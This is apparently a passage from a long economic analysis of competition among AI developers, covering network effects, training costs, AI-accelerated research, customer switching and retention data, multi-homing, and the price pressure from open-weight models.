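Complements create a network effect if customers value them and they work with only one supplier's product. In January 2024, OpenAI opened the GPT Store, a catalogue of customised versions of ChatGPT. People could make one by writing instructions and adding files, without programming. Two days later, Hagiu suggested that the store might lead OpenAI to benefit from both network effects and learning from data.

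Narayanan and Kapur call the GPT Store unsuccessful and consider plugins for Claude too thin to create meaningful switching costs. They think the AI market doesn't yet have the strong ecosystem effects that helped Windows, GitHub and the business software company SAP.

The store probably failed partly because its products contained so little. A console game takes a large team to make and runs only on the consoles it was written for. A customised version of ChatGPT might consist of a page of instructions, which anyone could paste into Claude or Gemini. Even if the store had attracted many good products, they would have given customers little reason to choose ChatGPT over its rivals.

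Another likely reason is that ordinary ChatGPT could already do much of what the customised versions did, and each new model could do more. Zhang and Zhang include this process in their model. In one simulation, the underlying AI model's abilities grow by 20% a year and 40% of that growth overlaps with what add-ons do. The add-ons' makers therefore lose 8% of their specialised know-how each year and have less than 30% left after 15 years. These rates are illustrative, but the process is a real difference between AI models and consoles, since new consoles don't include the games made for earlier ones.

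Add-ons lose less value if they depend on private data or specialised procedures, such as a drug company's protocols. But an add-on built around one company's data is of little use to anyone else. The add-ons most likely to survive therefore tie individual customers to a supplier rather than attract new ones.

Developer tools could also create a loop if programmers wrote their best tools for the most popular model. At present, many tools work with several models. Narayanan and Kapur think open standards could keep even the software that coordinates agents easy to replace, although AI companies have a strong commercial reason to control it.

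Users' skills could also create lock-in, as they did with the QWERTY keyboard. Narayanan and Kapur expect people to develop skills specific to one company's agents, much as office workers did with Microsoft Excel. But these skills probably transfer much more easily than a typist's finger movements, because agents take instructions in ordinary language. Someone who has learned to describe a task clearly to one agent can probably do so for another.

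### Fixed costs and the size of the market

Narechania's other argument is that AI may be a natural monopoly, because training is expensive and each query is cheap.

In the simplest case, training costs *F* and each query costs *c*, so supplying *Q* queries costs *F* + *cQ*. If two developers split those queries, each pays *F*, and the total rises to 2*F* + *cQ*. A single developer is therefore always cheaper, however small *F* is. By the strict definition, this makes almost any software a natural monopoly, but a second supplier may add little to the total cost.

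Goldstein and Salib's rough figures for OpenAI were $1 billion for training and $5 billion for running its models. A second developer that trained an equally expensive model and took half the customers would raise the total cost from $6 billion to $7 billion, or by 17%. If training cost $20 billion, the total would rise from $25 billion to $45 billion, or by 80%. Narechania similarly concedes that software in general has small fixed costs compared with a power plant and an electric grid, so competition wastes less.

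The ratio of fixed cost to demand also limits how many developers can survive. OpenAI's expected 2025 revenue of $13 billion, less $5 billion for running the models, leaves $8 billion. At the same prices, a market of that size could pay for eight developers to do one $1 billion training run each, ignoring salaries and other research. But Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing power for training the leading models has grown about 3.1-fold a year. If that growth continued and the money left over for training doubled each year, the market could support only about five developers after one year and two after three. If the money tripled each year, the number of developers would hardly change.

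Korinek and Vipra consider it unclear whether costs or demand will grow faster. Demand has grown quickly. Goldstein and Salib cite a news report that OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $25 billion a year by March 2026. But the cost of reaching any given level of ability is falling. They cite an estimate that it halves every eight months, which would let a rival match today's best model for half the price eight months from now. Scale therefore protects the most advanced models better than those a few months behind.

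Low prices can still drive developers out when fixed costs are modest. Korinek and Vipra reported that in late 2024 the leading companies' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. They also think rising investment needs helped push the start-ups Inflection AI, Adept and Character.ai into takeover-like deals with larger companies that year. A developer that earns nothing above its running costs can't pay even modest training costs, so developers need products different enough to let them charge more than the running cost. Goldstein and Salib think developers have such products, since some customers prefer Claude's personality or coding while others prefer ChatGPT.

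Scale could leave a market with very few developers, but it doesn't lock customers in.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Korinek and Vipra describe another route to dominance, which they call an intelligence feedback loop. A developer with better internal models than its rivals can do research faster, so its next model is further ahead. If progress doesn't become harder too quickly, the developer keeps pulling away. At the extreme, a model that improves itself without human help could give its developer a large monopoly. The loop doesn't depend on customers, so market shares might not show that it is under way.

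By late 2026 there was good evidence that AI was speeding up research at one leading developer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent months investigating Anthropic with access to internal information. A commentary on the findings, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), reports that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors.) METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration and found no bottleneck that would stop it.

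Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster. Anthropic told investors in its share sale filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation.

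*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, despite concern that this would show competitors where the company stood. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a METR analysis, fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year from February 2026, about seven times as fast. This means the annual improvement in perplexity rose from about 2% to 14%. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is left with when it predicts the next piece of text.

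The figures don't show that AI caused the change. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) offers the more ordinary explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 in similar terms. If gw is right, the rapid fall should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog, whereas it should continue or speed up if AI-driven research is the cause.

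Pretraining loss also can't show which company is ahead overall. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in response to OpenAI's figures, and loss falls over time at both companies. But Kaplan notes that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which accounted for much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3. OpenAI tested its models on its own code, so its figures aren't directly comparable with measurements on another company's data.

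Differences in speed-up between developers matter more for dominance than the average speed-up. If Anthropic doubled its pace while a rival's stayed the same, Anthropic would gain a year's worth of progress, measured at the old pace, on that rival every year. If all the leading developers sped up equally, the time gaps between them would stay the same, but the gaps in quality could still grow. For example, a challenger that follows the leader's path six months later is half a year's progress behind at the old pace. If both moved twice as fast, it would be a full year of old-pace progress behind, and at four times the pace, two years.

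Even without a network effect, a supplier with a large enough lead in quality can win most of a market. In the two-supplier model, a lead of 2.6 gave one supplier 93%. In one of Zhang and Zhang's simulations, a developer that permanently increased its research investment by 50% took nearly the whole market within five years, although the data loop was below its threshold. The result depends on customers caring about every improvement. Narayanan and Kapur think a growing share of uses don't need the best model, and customers with such uses could stay with a cheaper supplier however far ahead the leader got.

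The loop could also run into limits before the gaps became large. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) describes how better models supply more research labour, which adds to the total research effort and so produces better models. Progress at Anthropic roughly doubled without a shortage of computing power holding it back, which Davidson takes as evidence against such shortages stopping the loop early. Shortages could still slow it later, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and some ideas may work only in much larger models.

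Imitation also limits these loops. Narayanan and Kapur consider a runaway lead highly implausible, and note that the main advances in model development, including reinforcement learning, have spread among the leading companies at almost the same time. But that record comes from years when people did nearly all the research and took ideas with them when they moved between companies, so it is weaker evidence about a period when a company's own AI systems do more of the research. A developer that sells its best model also gives rivals a research tool, so the loop favours the leader most when it keeps that model to itself.

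## The cost of changing model, and how many customers use several

If a rival releases a better model next year, the developer of this year's best model may lose customers. How many it loses depends on how much work it takes to switch and how many customers already pay a second supplier. Switching can require anything from editing a few lines of code to rebuilding a company's daily routines.

### What a move involves

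Suppose a company's software sorts complaints by sending each one to a GPT model. Many other providers accept requests in OpenAI's format, so in simple cases a programmer can switch to one of them by changing only the internet address, access key and model name in the requests. Features that providers handle differently, such as the way a model calls an outside tool, need more work.

Routing services remove most of even this work. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenRouter, the leading service, which gives programmers a single interface to hundreds of models and lets them name a fallback if their first choice is unavailable. It charges 5.5% on purchases of credit, so a customer who buys $10,000 of credit a month pays a monthly fee of $550. Moving a long conversation between providers also costs more, because it loses the large discount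 that providers give on text they have recently processed and stored.

Most spending doesn't pass through OpenRouter. Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* estimates that OpenRouter's revenue was running at $140 million a year in July 2026. If all of that came from the 5.5% fee, customers would be spending about $2.5 billion a year through the service. OpenAI's revenue alone was running at over $40 billion a year that quarter, according to the *Financial Times* story *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users*. Some companies use other routing services or run their own, so OpenRouter's size understates how many companies can switch models this way.

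Prompts take longer to move than API calls. The complaint sorter's instructions may have grown to several pages, with many sentences added because the old model once got something wrong. A new model may not need those sentences, and it will make different mistakes. To find them, the company has to test the new model on old complaints that have already been sorted correctly. This could take an afternoon if the company already has a test set, and weeks if it doesn't.

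Customers have to do much of the work of switching models anyway, because developers keep replacing their own. Suppose a company spends $10,000 a month on a model, and a rival charges 20% less. If rewriting and retesting for the rival's model would take $12,000 of staff time, the company would recover that in six months. But if upgrading to its current supplier's next model would take $8,000 of the same work, the only cost tying the company to that supplier is the extra $4,000, which it would recover in two months.

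Chatbots and other finished products also hold a customer's files and memory (the notes an assistant keeps about a user between conversations). Files are easy to download and upload again. Some assistants have a tool for importing memory. The user asks the old assistant to write out its notes and pastes them into the new one. This carries over plain facts, such as a user's job or diet, but not the conversations behind them.

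Companies often also have to move a search index and a fine-tuned model. The index stores each passage of the company's documents as a list of numbers so that a model can find relevant passages. Different suppliers' models produce different numbers, so the company has to process all its documents again, which takes computing time but little thought. A fine-tuned model has had extra training on the company's own examples. If the model is closed, the company can take the examples but has to pay for the training again elsewhere.

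Agents have more parts, and a common standard covers some of them. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024, and OpenAI and Google later adopted it. MCP gives AI products one way to connect to outside tools and data, such as a calendar or a sales database. Connecting 5 AI products to 20 tools takes 100 connectors without a standard but 25 with one, because each product and each tool needs only one connector. MCP therefore makes switching cheaper. It also weakens the network effect from complements, because a tool built for one supplier's customers also works for other suppliers' customers.

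MCP doesn't cover the layer that coordinates the agents. This layer sets the order of their work, limits which files and tools each one can use, and handles failed steps (Marshall 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). A company that changes platforms has to rewrite the rules for all three.

It also has to test more thoroughly than the complaint sorter's owner did, because errors add up over many steps. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, an agent completes 50 steps without a mistake in about 61% of runs. At 98%, that falls to about 36%. Two models that seem equally good in a chat window can therefore perform very differently as agents.

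Finally, staff have to learn the new system. Even if their skill at instructing agents carries over, they have to find out which jobs the new agent does badly.

### How long consumers stay

The best evidence on consumers comes from card payments. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) uses US credit and debit card records for 174 million people, from January 2021 to April 2026, to identify payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which makes Grok. The main analysis includes only months in which a person made at least 20 transactions, so that the card was probably their main one (Nordqvist, 2026, *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*). This leaves 82 million people, of whom 2.9% were paying for at least one of the four services in April 2026.

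Between 20% and 45% of customers were still subscribed a year after first paying, depending on the AI provider. According to a Chinese news report on the Harvard study, 凤凰网's *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费，ChatGPT等一年留存率暴跌超5成* (2026), OpenAI kept the most customers, about 45%, followed by xAI with 33% and Anthropic with 30%. Netflix and Spotify kept nearly 70%.

The same report gives OpenAI's retention after one month as 77%. After that, the monthly loss of customers averaged only about 5%. Many people seem to try a subscription and drop it within the first month, while those who stay are fairly loyal. This may be why PNC Bank data, reported in CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions*, suggested that AI subscriptions were "getting stickier".

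People who cancel may also keep using the free version of the same chatbot, which card records don't show. Low retention is good evidence that providers can't count on customers to keep paying, but weaker evidence that customers switch to rivals.

Egan and colleagues found that switching increases around major model releases. According to 凤凰网, when OpenAI or Anthropic released a stronger model, the share of users who moved to that company from a rival, or renewed, rose by about 25% that month and by 23% the month after.

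*Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future* (Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. It found that each major launch coincided with growth in the whole market, so Claude gained users when OpenAI released a model, and OpenAI gained users when Anthropic released one. Both findings can be true. If 100 people leave Claude for a new GPT model while 300 newcomers try Claude, its user base grows by 200 despite the switching. Records that follow the same people over time can show this switching, which total user numbers hide.

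Consumers can also react quickly to things other than quality. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* reports that ChatGPT uninstalls jumped after OpenAI made a deal with the US Department of Defense in February 2026. Claude reached first place in the US App Store that month, after Anthropic publicly declined a similar contract.

### Why fewer consumers pay for two

Egan and colleagues found that using several providers was common among paying consumers but had declined as each provider's abilities expanded. When one chatbot was better at images and another at code, someone who wanted both had a reason to pay for two subscriptions, but a second subscription adds less once each service does nearly everything.

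In their published figures, only 0.5% of consumers paid Anthropic in April 2026, so at most 0.5% multi-homed by paying both Anthropic and OpenAI, or about 17% of the 2.9% who paid any supplier. In the two-supplier model, an even split of the market becomes unstable once the network effect is stronger than 2. Multi-homing by 17% of customers would raise that threshold only to about 2.4.

Egan and colleagues also estimated a model of demand. Someone might pay for both ChatGPT and Claude because they like AI in general, or because each service makes the other more useful. The researchers separated these explanations by following the same people's choices over time. They found that people differ greatly in how much they value AI, but much less in which provider they prefer. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports a correlation of 0.89 between people's tastes for OpenAI and for Anthropic. It gives the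 price elasticity of demand as about −4.6, meaning that a 1% price rise would drive away about 4.6% of paying customers.

Egan and colleagues conclude that competition will keep providers' pricing power low unless one of them gets far ahead on quality. This is convincing if network effects are weak, but if they are strong, the conditions the paper describes would make the market more likely to tip. Varied tastes and the use of several services help keep a market split, and both appear to be weak or weakening among consumers. If providers found a way to make a chatbot more useful to each user as others joined, few consumers would prefer the smaller service strongly enough to stay with it.

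### Counting businesses and measuring use

Businesses are much more likely than consumers to pay two suppliers. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment, publishes a monthly index of which AI developers its customers pay. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that in October 2026, 44.8% of these businesses paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 56.8% paid at least one AI provider.

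The first two figures add up to 85.4%, which double-counts businesses that pay both companies. Only 56.8% of businesses pay for AI, so at least 85.4 − 56.8 = 28.6% pay both companies, which is half of those that pay for AI. If half of all customers used both suppliers equally, the network effect needed to tip the market would double, from 2 to 4.

But a business can pay two suppliers and send nearly all its work to one. Suppose a fraction *m* of customers use both suppliers, and each gives a share *w* of its use to the one it likes less. If network size affects their choice of favourite in the same way as other customers' choice of supplier, splitting their use multiplies the gap between the networks by 1 − 2*mw*. The market then tips when the network effect is above 2/(1 − 2*mw*).

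| Share of use that goes to the second supplier | Threshold if 50% of customers multi-home | Threshold if 80% multi-home |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.00 | 10.00 |
| 25% | 2.67 | 3.33 |
| 10% | 2.22 | 2.38 |
| 5% | 2.11 | 2.17 |

If customers who multi-home send only 10% of their use to a second supplier, it makes little difference whether 50% or 80% of customers multi-home. Data on how businesses divide their use suggest that the lower rows are the realistic ones.

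Demirer and colleagues studied API use with data from OpenRouter and from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that sells access to models. The share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025. Most firms that used several models relied on one for more than 90% of their use. Demirer and colleagues interpret this as experimentation rather than a lasting division of work between models.

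These figures count models rather than developers. A firm that used a large GPT model for hard questions and a small one for easy questions would count as multi-homing, even though a fault in OpenAI's training could affect both. The figures therefore overstate how well firms spread their use across model families. They understate it in another way, because Azure didn't yet offer Anthropic's models and a firm could have been buying Claude elsewhere. Several of the researchers work for Microsoft or Amazon, which both sell access to models.

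Surveys often count trials as use. eWEEK's *OpenAI Still Leads in Enterprise AI Arms Race* reports a survey by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in which 81% of large companies had three or more model families "in testing or production". The firm's own account, *Leaders, Gainers and Unexpected Winners in the Enterprise AI Arms Race*, reports that 44% of companies used Anthropic's models in production and just over 63% used them in testing or production. Nearly a third of that larger group were therefore only testing them.

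Ramp's index gives a business with one $20 subscription the same weight as one that spends millions. Kharazian reports that 1% of businesses account for 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive. Firms in that top 1% typically spend $10,200 per employee per month, against $16.32 at the median firm. The overlap of 28.6% is therefore very weak evidence of how most of the money is divided, because a small group of technology and finance companies spends most of it.

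A business that pays both Anthropic and OpenAI may use them for different work. Its programmers may all use Claude Code while its sales staff all use ChatGPT. Each team would then have one supplier, and the market for each kind of work could tip separately.

Even a little-used second account makes it easier for a company to leave its main supplier. The company has already signed a contract with the second supplier, checked its security and given some staff experience with its models, so it could move the rest of its work much faster than a company starting from nothing. The number of accounts therefore helps in estimating switching costs, although the share of use is a better measure of the strength of the network effect.

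Customers may stay with one developer even when switching is easy. On OpenRouter, where changing models takes a few keystrokes, Demirer and colleagues found that new versions of Anthropic's Sonnet models took most of their use from older Sonnets and had little effect on other developers' models. They think some customers prefer Anthropic's models. Habit could produce the same pattern, and so could the need to retest prompts, if retesting takes less work within a model family.

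### Interchangeable models and sticky products

Narayanan and Kapur expect models to stay interchangeable while the products and agents built on them become hard to replace. They start from the Bertrand paradox, a result in economics about firms that sell identical products. If one firm charges slightly less than the others, it wins every customer, so the price falls until it just covers the cost of producing one more unit. They think the sale of model output fits this theory unusually well, partly because the leading developers have similar costs.

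Switching costs let a supplier charge more than its rivals without losing customers. Suppose two suppliers could each serve a customer at a cost of $1,000 a month, and moving would cost the customer $6,000. Even if the rival charged only $1,000, a customer planning one year ahead would pay the current supplier up to $1,500 a month before leaving became worthwhile.

Developers have a strong reason to make it harder for customers to change models. Narayanan and Kapur cite estimates that investment in AI infrastructure will reach $4 trillion to $8 trillion by the early 2030s. Recovering that over five years at a 5% profit margin would take $16 trillion to $32 trillion of revenue a year, and the higher figure is about a quarter of the world economy. They looked at six earlier industries that needed expensive infrastructure, including railways and telecommunications, and found that the builders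 usually kept little of the value it created. Cloud computing was a partial exception. Cloud companies kept customers by charging them to take data out, committing them to minimum spending and selling services that worked only on the company's own systems.

AI companies can copy much of this. They already offer businesses multi-year agreements and prepaid credits. Google and Microsoft can also include an assistant in office software that a customer already pays for, which makes the assistant seem free and leaves rivals with no price to undercut. Narayanan and Kapur think the material that builds up around a model matters most. They compare replacing established business software to "open-heart surgery", and expect agents that know a company's unwritten routines to be even harder to remove.

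Their argument also has weak points, some of which they raise themselves. Large companies employ professional buyers who won't sign unless they can leave later. Much of the data that would tie a customer to an AI company is in systems run by other firms, such as Salesforce and SAP. And in the consumer market, products haven't yet proved much better than models at keeping customers. ChatGPT has memory and stored files, but more than half of its new paying customers stop paying within a year.

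Businesses may well behave differently from consumers. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) reports that the median company selling software to businesses kept 91% of its existing revenue over a year. This figure measures revenue rather than customer numbers and covers established software, so it isn't a forecast for agents. But it shows that business customers can be far more loyal than the consumers in the card data.

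Marshall's report on a survey by the news site VentureBeat gives early evidence on whether businesses have begun to settle on one agent platform. In August 2026, the site surveyed 169 people at organisations with at least 100 employees. OpenAI's tools for building agents were in use at 75 of the organisations and were the primary platform at 52. Anthropic's were in use at 45 but primary at only 17, which is another reason not to assume that an organisation is committed to a platform because it has installed it.

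The survey can't show whether companies keep the same primary platform. Microsoft led in the April–May wave, Anthropic in June, Microsoft again in July and OpenAI in August. But companies don't rebuild their agents every month, and Marshall attributes the changes at least partly to differences in who answered. Surveying the same companies each time would be much more useful.

A third of respondents expected to coordinate their agents through a mixture of a model provider's system and outside software by the end of 2026, and 26% expected to use a service managed by the provider. When asked what worried them about giving a provider that role, 28% chose inflexibility across models and tools, and 16% chose lock-in. If these companies do use a mixture, some of the strongest lock-in that Narayanan and Kapur predict may not develop.

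### Attachment to GPT-4o

Users can be reluctant to switch models because they are attached to one model's manner. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, users who liked the older model's manner protested under the slogan #Keep4o, and OpenAI restored it. Narayanan and Kapur call this attachment a form of lock-in with no clear equivalent in earlier software.

The episode is good evidence that some people care which model they talk to, even when its developer offers a more capable one. It is weaker evidence of loyalty to a company, because these users were resisting a move from one OpenAI model to another, and an angry customer might have left for a rival whose model felt more familiar. Unlike a typist who prefers QWERTY and can keep an old keyboard for decades, users of a closed model can keep it only as long as its developer runs it.

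Narayanan and Kapur also suggest a less emotional reason to stay with a model. In work that depends on judgement, such as writing a strategy, buyers often can't tell whether one model's advice was better than another's, even afterwards. They then rely on reputation, as they do when choosing a lawyer. This could make buyers slow to switch even if switching cost nothing.

### When Anthropic withdrew two models

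A sudden withdrawal in June 2026 forced some customers to switch models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply, while its other models stayed available. A developer blog post, *Claude Fable 5 Went Offline in 72 Hours*, reports that calls to both models returned errors that same evening, with no transition period. Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July.

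Customers had taken up Fable 5 quickly. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026), based on data from another routing service, found that within four days Fable 5 was getting 22 requests for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. This suggests that many developers found it easy to try a new model from a supplier they already used.

Customers did not rush to other suppliers. The *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic's revenue growth dipped in June, largely because of the withdrawal, and then recovered. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, described growing interest in open-weight models and in systems that combine several developers' models, but said it would be "wildly overstating it" to claim a mass switch. One such system, built by the legal AI company Harvey with Fireworks, gave most of the work to an open-weight model and used Anthropic's Opus as an adviser. If such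 designs spread, companies will divide their work between suppliers more evenly than they did in the Azure data.

This does not prove that customers were locked in to Anthropic. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few companies could have built much that depended on it, and customers could return to Opus 4.8 by changing the model's name. The withdrawal tested how easily customers could replace one Claude model with another. The share of Fable 5's requests that went to GPT or Gemini models instead of older Claude models would be better evidence of loyalty to Claude models.

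Even switching between models from the same company required some care. The research firm Gartner advised companies not to rely on Anthropic's automatic fallback to its other models. It recommended choosing a replacement from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google for each kind of work, and pausing work where lower quality or changes in safety behaviour would be unacceptable. A company that had already tested a second supplier's model could follow this advice in hours, even if it normally sent that supplier almost no work.

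When Fable 5 returned, many businesses didn't go back to it. Gizmodo's *Business Are Shunning Anthropic's Fable 5 for Cheaper Models* reports Ramp data from 70,000 businesses in which the older, cheaper Opus 4.8 was ahead of Fable 5. After its release in late July, Opus 5, another cheaper Anthropic model, overtook Fable 5 in business spending. Price is the most likely reason, though some companies may also have been wary of a model that had already disappeared once. These customers chose other models even though Anthropic's most capable one was available, and many of them chose another Anthropic model.

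## Open-weight models and fast followers

When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, its customers could no longer use it. A company that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using its copy. The developer can charge more for the next version, but it can't take back the old one or raise its price. Open models that are good enough to replace a leading developer's model therefore limit what that developer can charge.

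### How a published model limits the leader

Few customers run the largest open models themselves. According to the blogger scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the parameters would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than any single AI chip holds. Most customers instead buy API access from a host, a company that runs the model on its own computers.

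Any firm with enough chips can host an open model. Demirer and colleagues counted 90 companies selling access to models on OpenRouter by December 2025, up from 27 in November 2024, and most of the newcomers served open models. Fourteen open models had at least ten hosts each, while most closed models had a single seller. Hosts of the same model compete on price and speed. In a typical week, prices changed for 10.5% of open-model usage, compared with 0.9% of closed-model usage.

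This competition limits the leader's price. Suppose hosts charge $1 for an open model's answer to a legal question, and that answer is worth $8 to the customer, while the leader's better answer is worth $10. The leader can then charge at most $3, because at any higher price the customer does better with the open model. Once an open model gives an equally good answer, the limit falls to $1. The leader can charge the full value of an answer only for work that no open model can do.

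The time open models take to catch up affects how quickly a developer must recover its training costs. If a training run costs $1 billion and an open model matches the result after four months, the developer has to earn $250 million a month above its running costs to break even by then. If the open model takes eight months, the developer needs $125 million a month.

### The fast-follower argument

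Goldstein and Salib expect leads to stay short for two reasons. The first is that capability rises slowly with computing power, following a power law in which each tenfold increase cuts a model's error by the same proportion. If that proportion were 10%, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power would have an error only 11% higher.

The second reason is that the cost of reaching a given capability is falling rapidly. If it halves every eight months, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $12.5 million in two years. Goldstein and Salib compare this to a railway industry in which the cost of laying track falls just as fast, so the first company to build a line wouldn't keep its advantage for long.

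Goldstein and Salib's main example is DeepSeek V3. OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. In December 2024, DeepSeek released V3, which was far better than GPT-4 and only slightly behind OpenAI's best model, and reported a training cost of just over $5 million. The two releases were 21 months apart, not a year as Goldstein and Salib say. Over that time, the usual fall in costs would have brought $100 million down to about $16 million, roughly three times what DeepSeek reported.

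Critics object that the $5 million leaves out the research that made such a cheap model possible. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too, and that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's work for about $5 million. That may be enough to repeat V3, but a follower chasing this year's best model has to run new experiments. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) still used much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs.

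Goldstein and Salib also say that matching the best model six months later is cheap, but by their own figures the wait saves only about 40%, so a $1 billion model would still cost about $600 million. To stay that close cheaply, a follower must accept a somewhat worse model or find other savings, for example by learning from the leader's model.

### How far behind open models are

Evaluators usually measure an open model's lag as the time since a closed model first reached the same score. Kimi K2.6, for example, came out in April 2026 and scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's capability index. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025, so K2.6 was at least five months behind. Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were four months behind on average between January and May 2026. That estimate predates Kimi K3 and Fable 5.

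The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a longer lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4. Its nine benchmarks included two that developers couldn't have trained on, which may partly explain the difference. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects its more recent results on hacking and furniture assembly.

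| Evaluator | Date | What it tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| CAISI | Spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4, in five fields | About 8 months |
| UK AISI | Summer 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

Evaluators disagree about the trend. *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports that UK AISI found the lag on hacking had narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025, while CAISI's broader tests showed the gap growing.

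How well the open-weight model Kimi K3 competes with US models depends on the task. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in users' votes and cost 40% less. But in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. Open models can therefore hold down the price of everyday work while leading developers still charge a premium for long, difficult tasks.

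### Why cheap models have a small share

Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost 87% to 90% less than closed models with the same benchmark scores. Yet open models' share of usage on OpenRouter was about 25% in January 2025, rose to 45% by August and was back at 25% in December. The paper's introduction describes the share as consistently below 30%, which doesn't match its own weekly data. Among businesses, open models had 19% of usage in 2026, up from 11% a year earlier, and 4% of spending, according to *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic.

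Open models' 4% share of revenue is mostly a result of low prices. If 19% of usage brings in 4% of revenue, a unit of open-model usage costs about 18% as much as a unit from a closed model. It is puzzling that open models had only 19% of usage at such low prices.

Benchmarks may miss differences in quality. DeepSeek's R1 model caused a stir in January 2025, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that almost nobody used it for economically valuable work. They think Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 are different because these models can do many of the coding and agent tasks that brought Anthropic its revenue.

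When mistakes are expensive, even a small difference in quality can cancel out a 90% discount. Suppose a coding task costs $2 with a closed model and 20 cents with an open one, and each failure takes $25 of a programmer's time to fix. The open model is the worse buy if it fails just 8 percentage points more often. For translating product reviews, where a mistake costs almost nothing, the open model is clearly the better buy. Mozilla's chief technology officer, quoted in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), compared using frontier AI for everyday work to "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods". OpenRouter's customers made much the same distinction between tasks, using models close to the frontier for programming and much weaker ones for translation and role-play.

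The discount can also be smaller than it looks, because a model that is cheaper per word may use more words to finish a task. When CAISI compared the cost of completing benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini.

Demirer and colleagues suggest that customers may also worry about privacy, customer support or an unfamiliar brand. An American host can keep a customer's data out of China, though it can't settle doubts about how a Chinese company trained the model. But reputations rarely change fast enough to explain a share that nearly doubled and then fell back within a year. The share fell as customers adopted new closed models from xAI, including one for coding. OpenRouter's customers are mostly young companies, however, and a bank may care much more about having a supplier it can hold responsible.

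Adaptation costs could keep customers with closed models too. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a company that learns an AI system's quirks as it uses it. Adapting the next model from the same family then costs less than adapting a rival's, so the company may stay even if the rival is cheaper. This probably explains why companies keep closed models in existing software better than why they choose them for new projects. Menlo estimates that business spending on AI grew 5.4-fold in a year, so more than 80% of it was new, and companies could have started many of the new projects on an open model. Quality on difficult work looks like a more important reason to use closed models than adaptation costs.

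### Followers that learn from the leader

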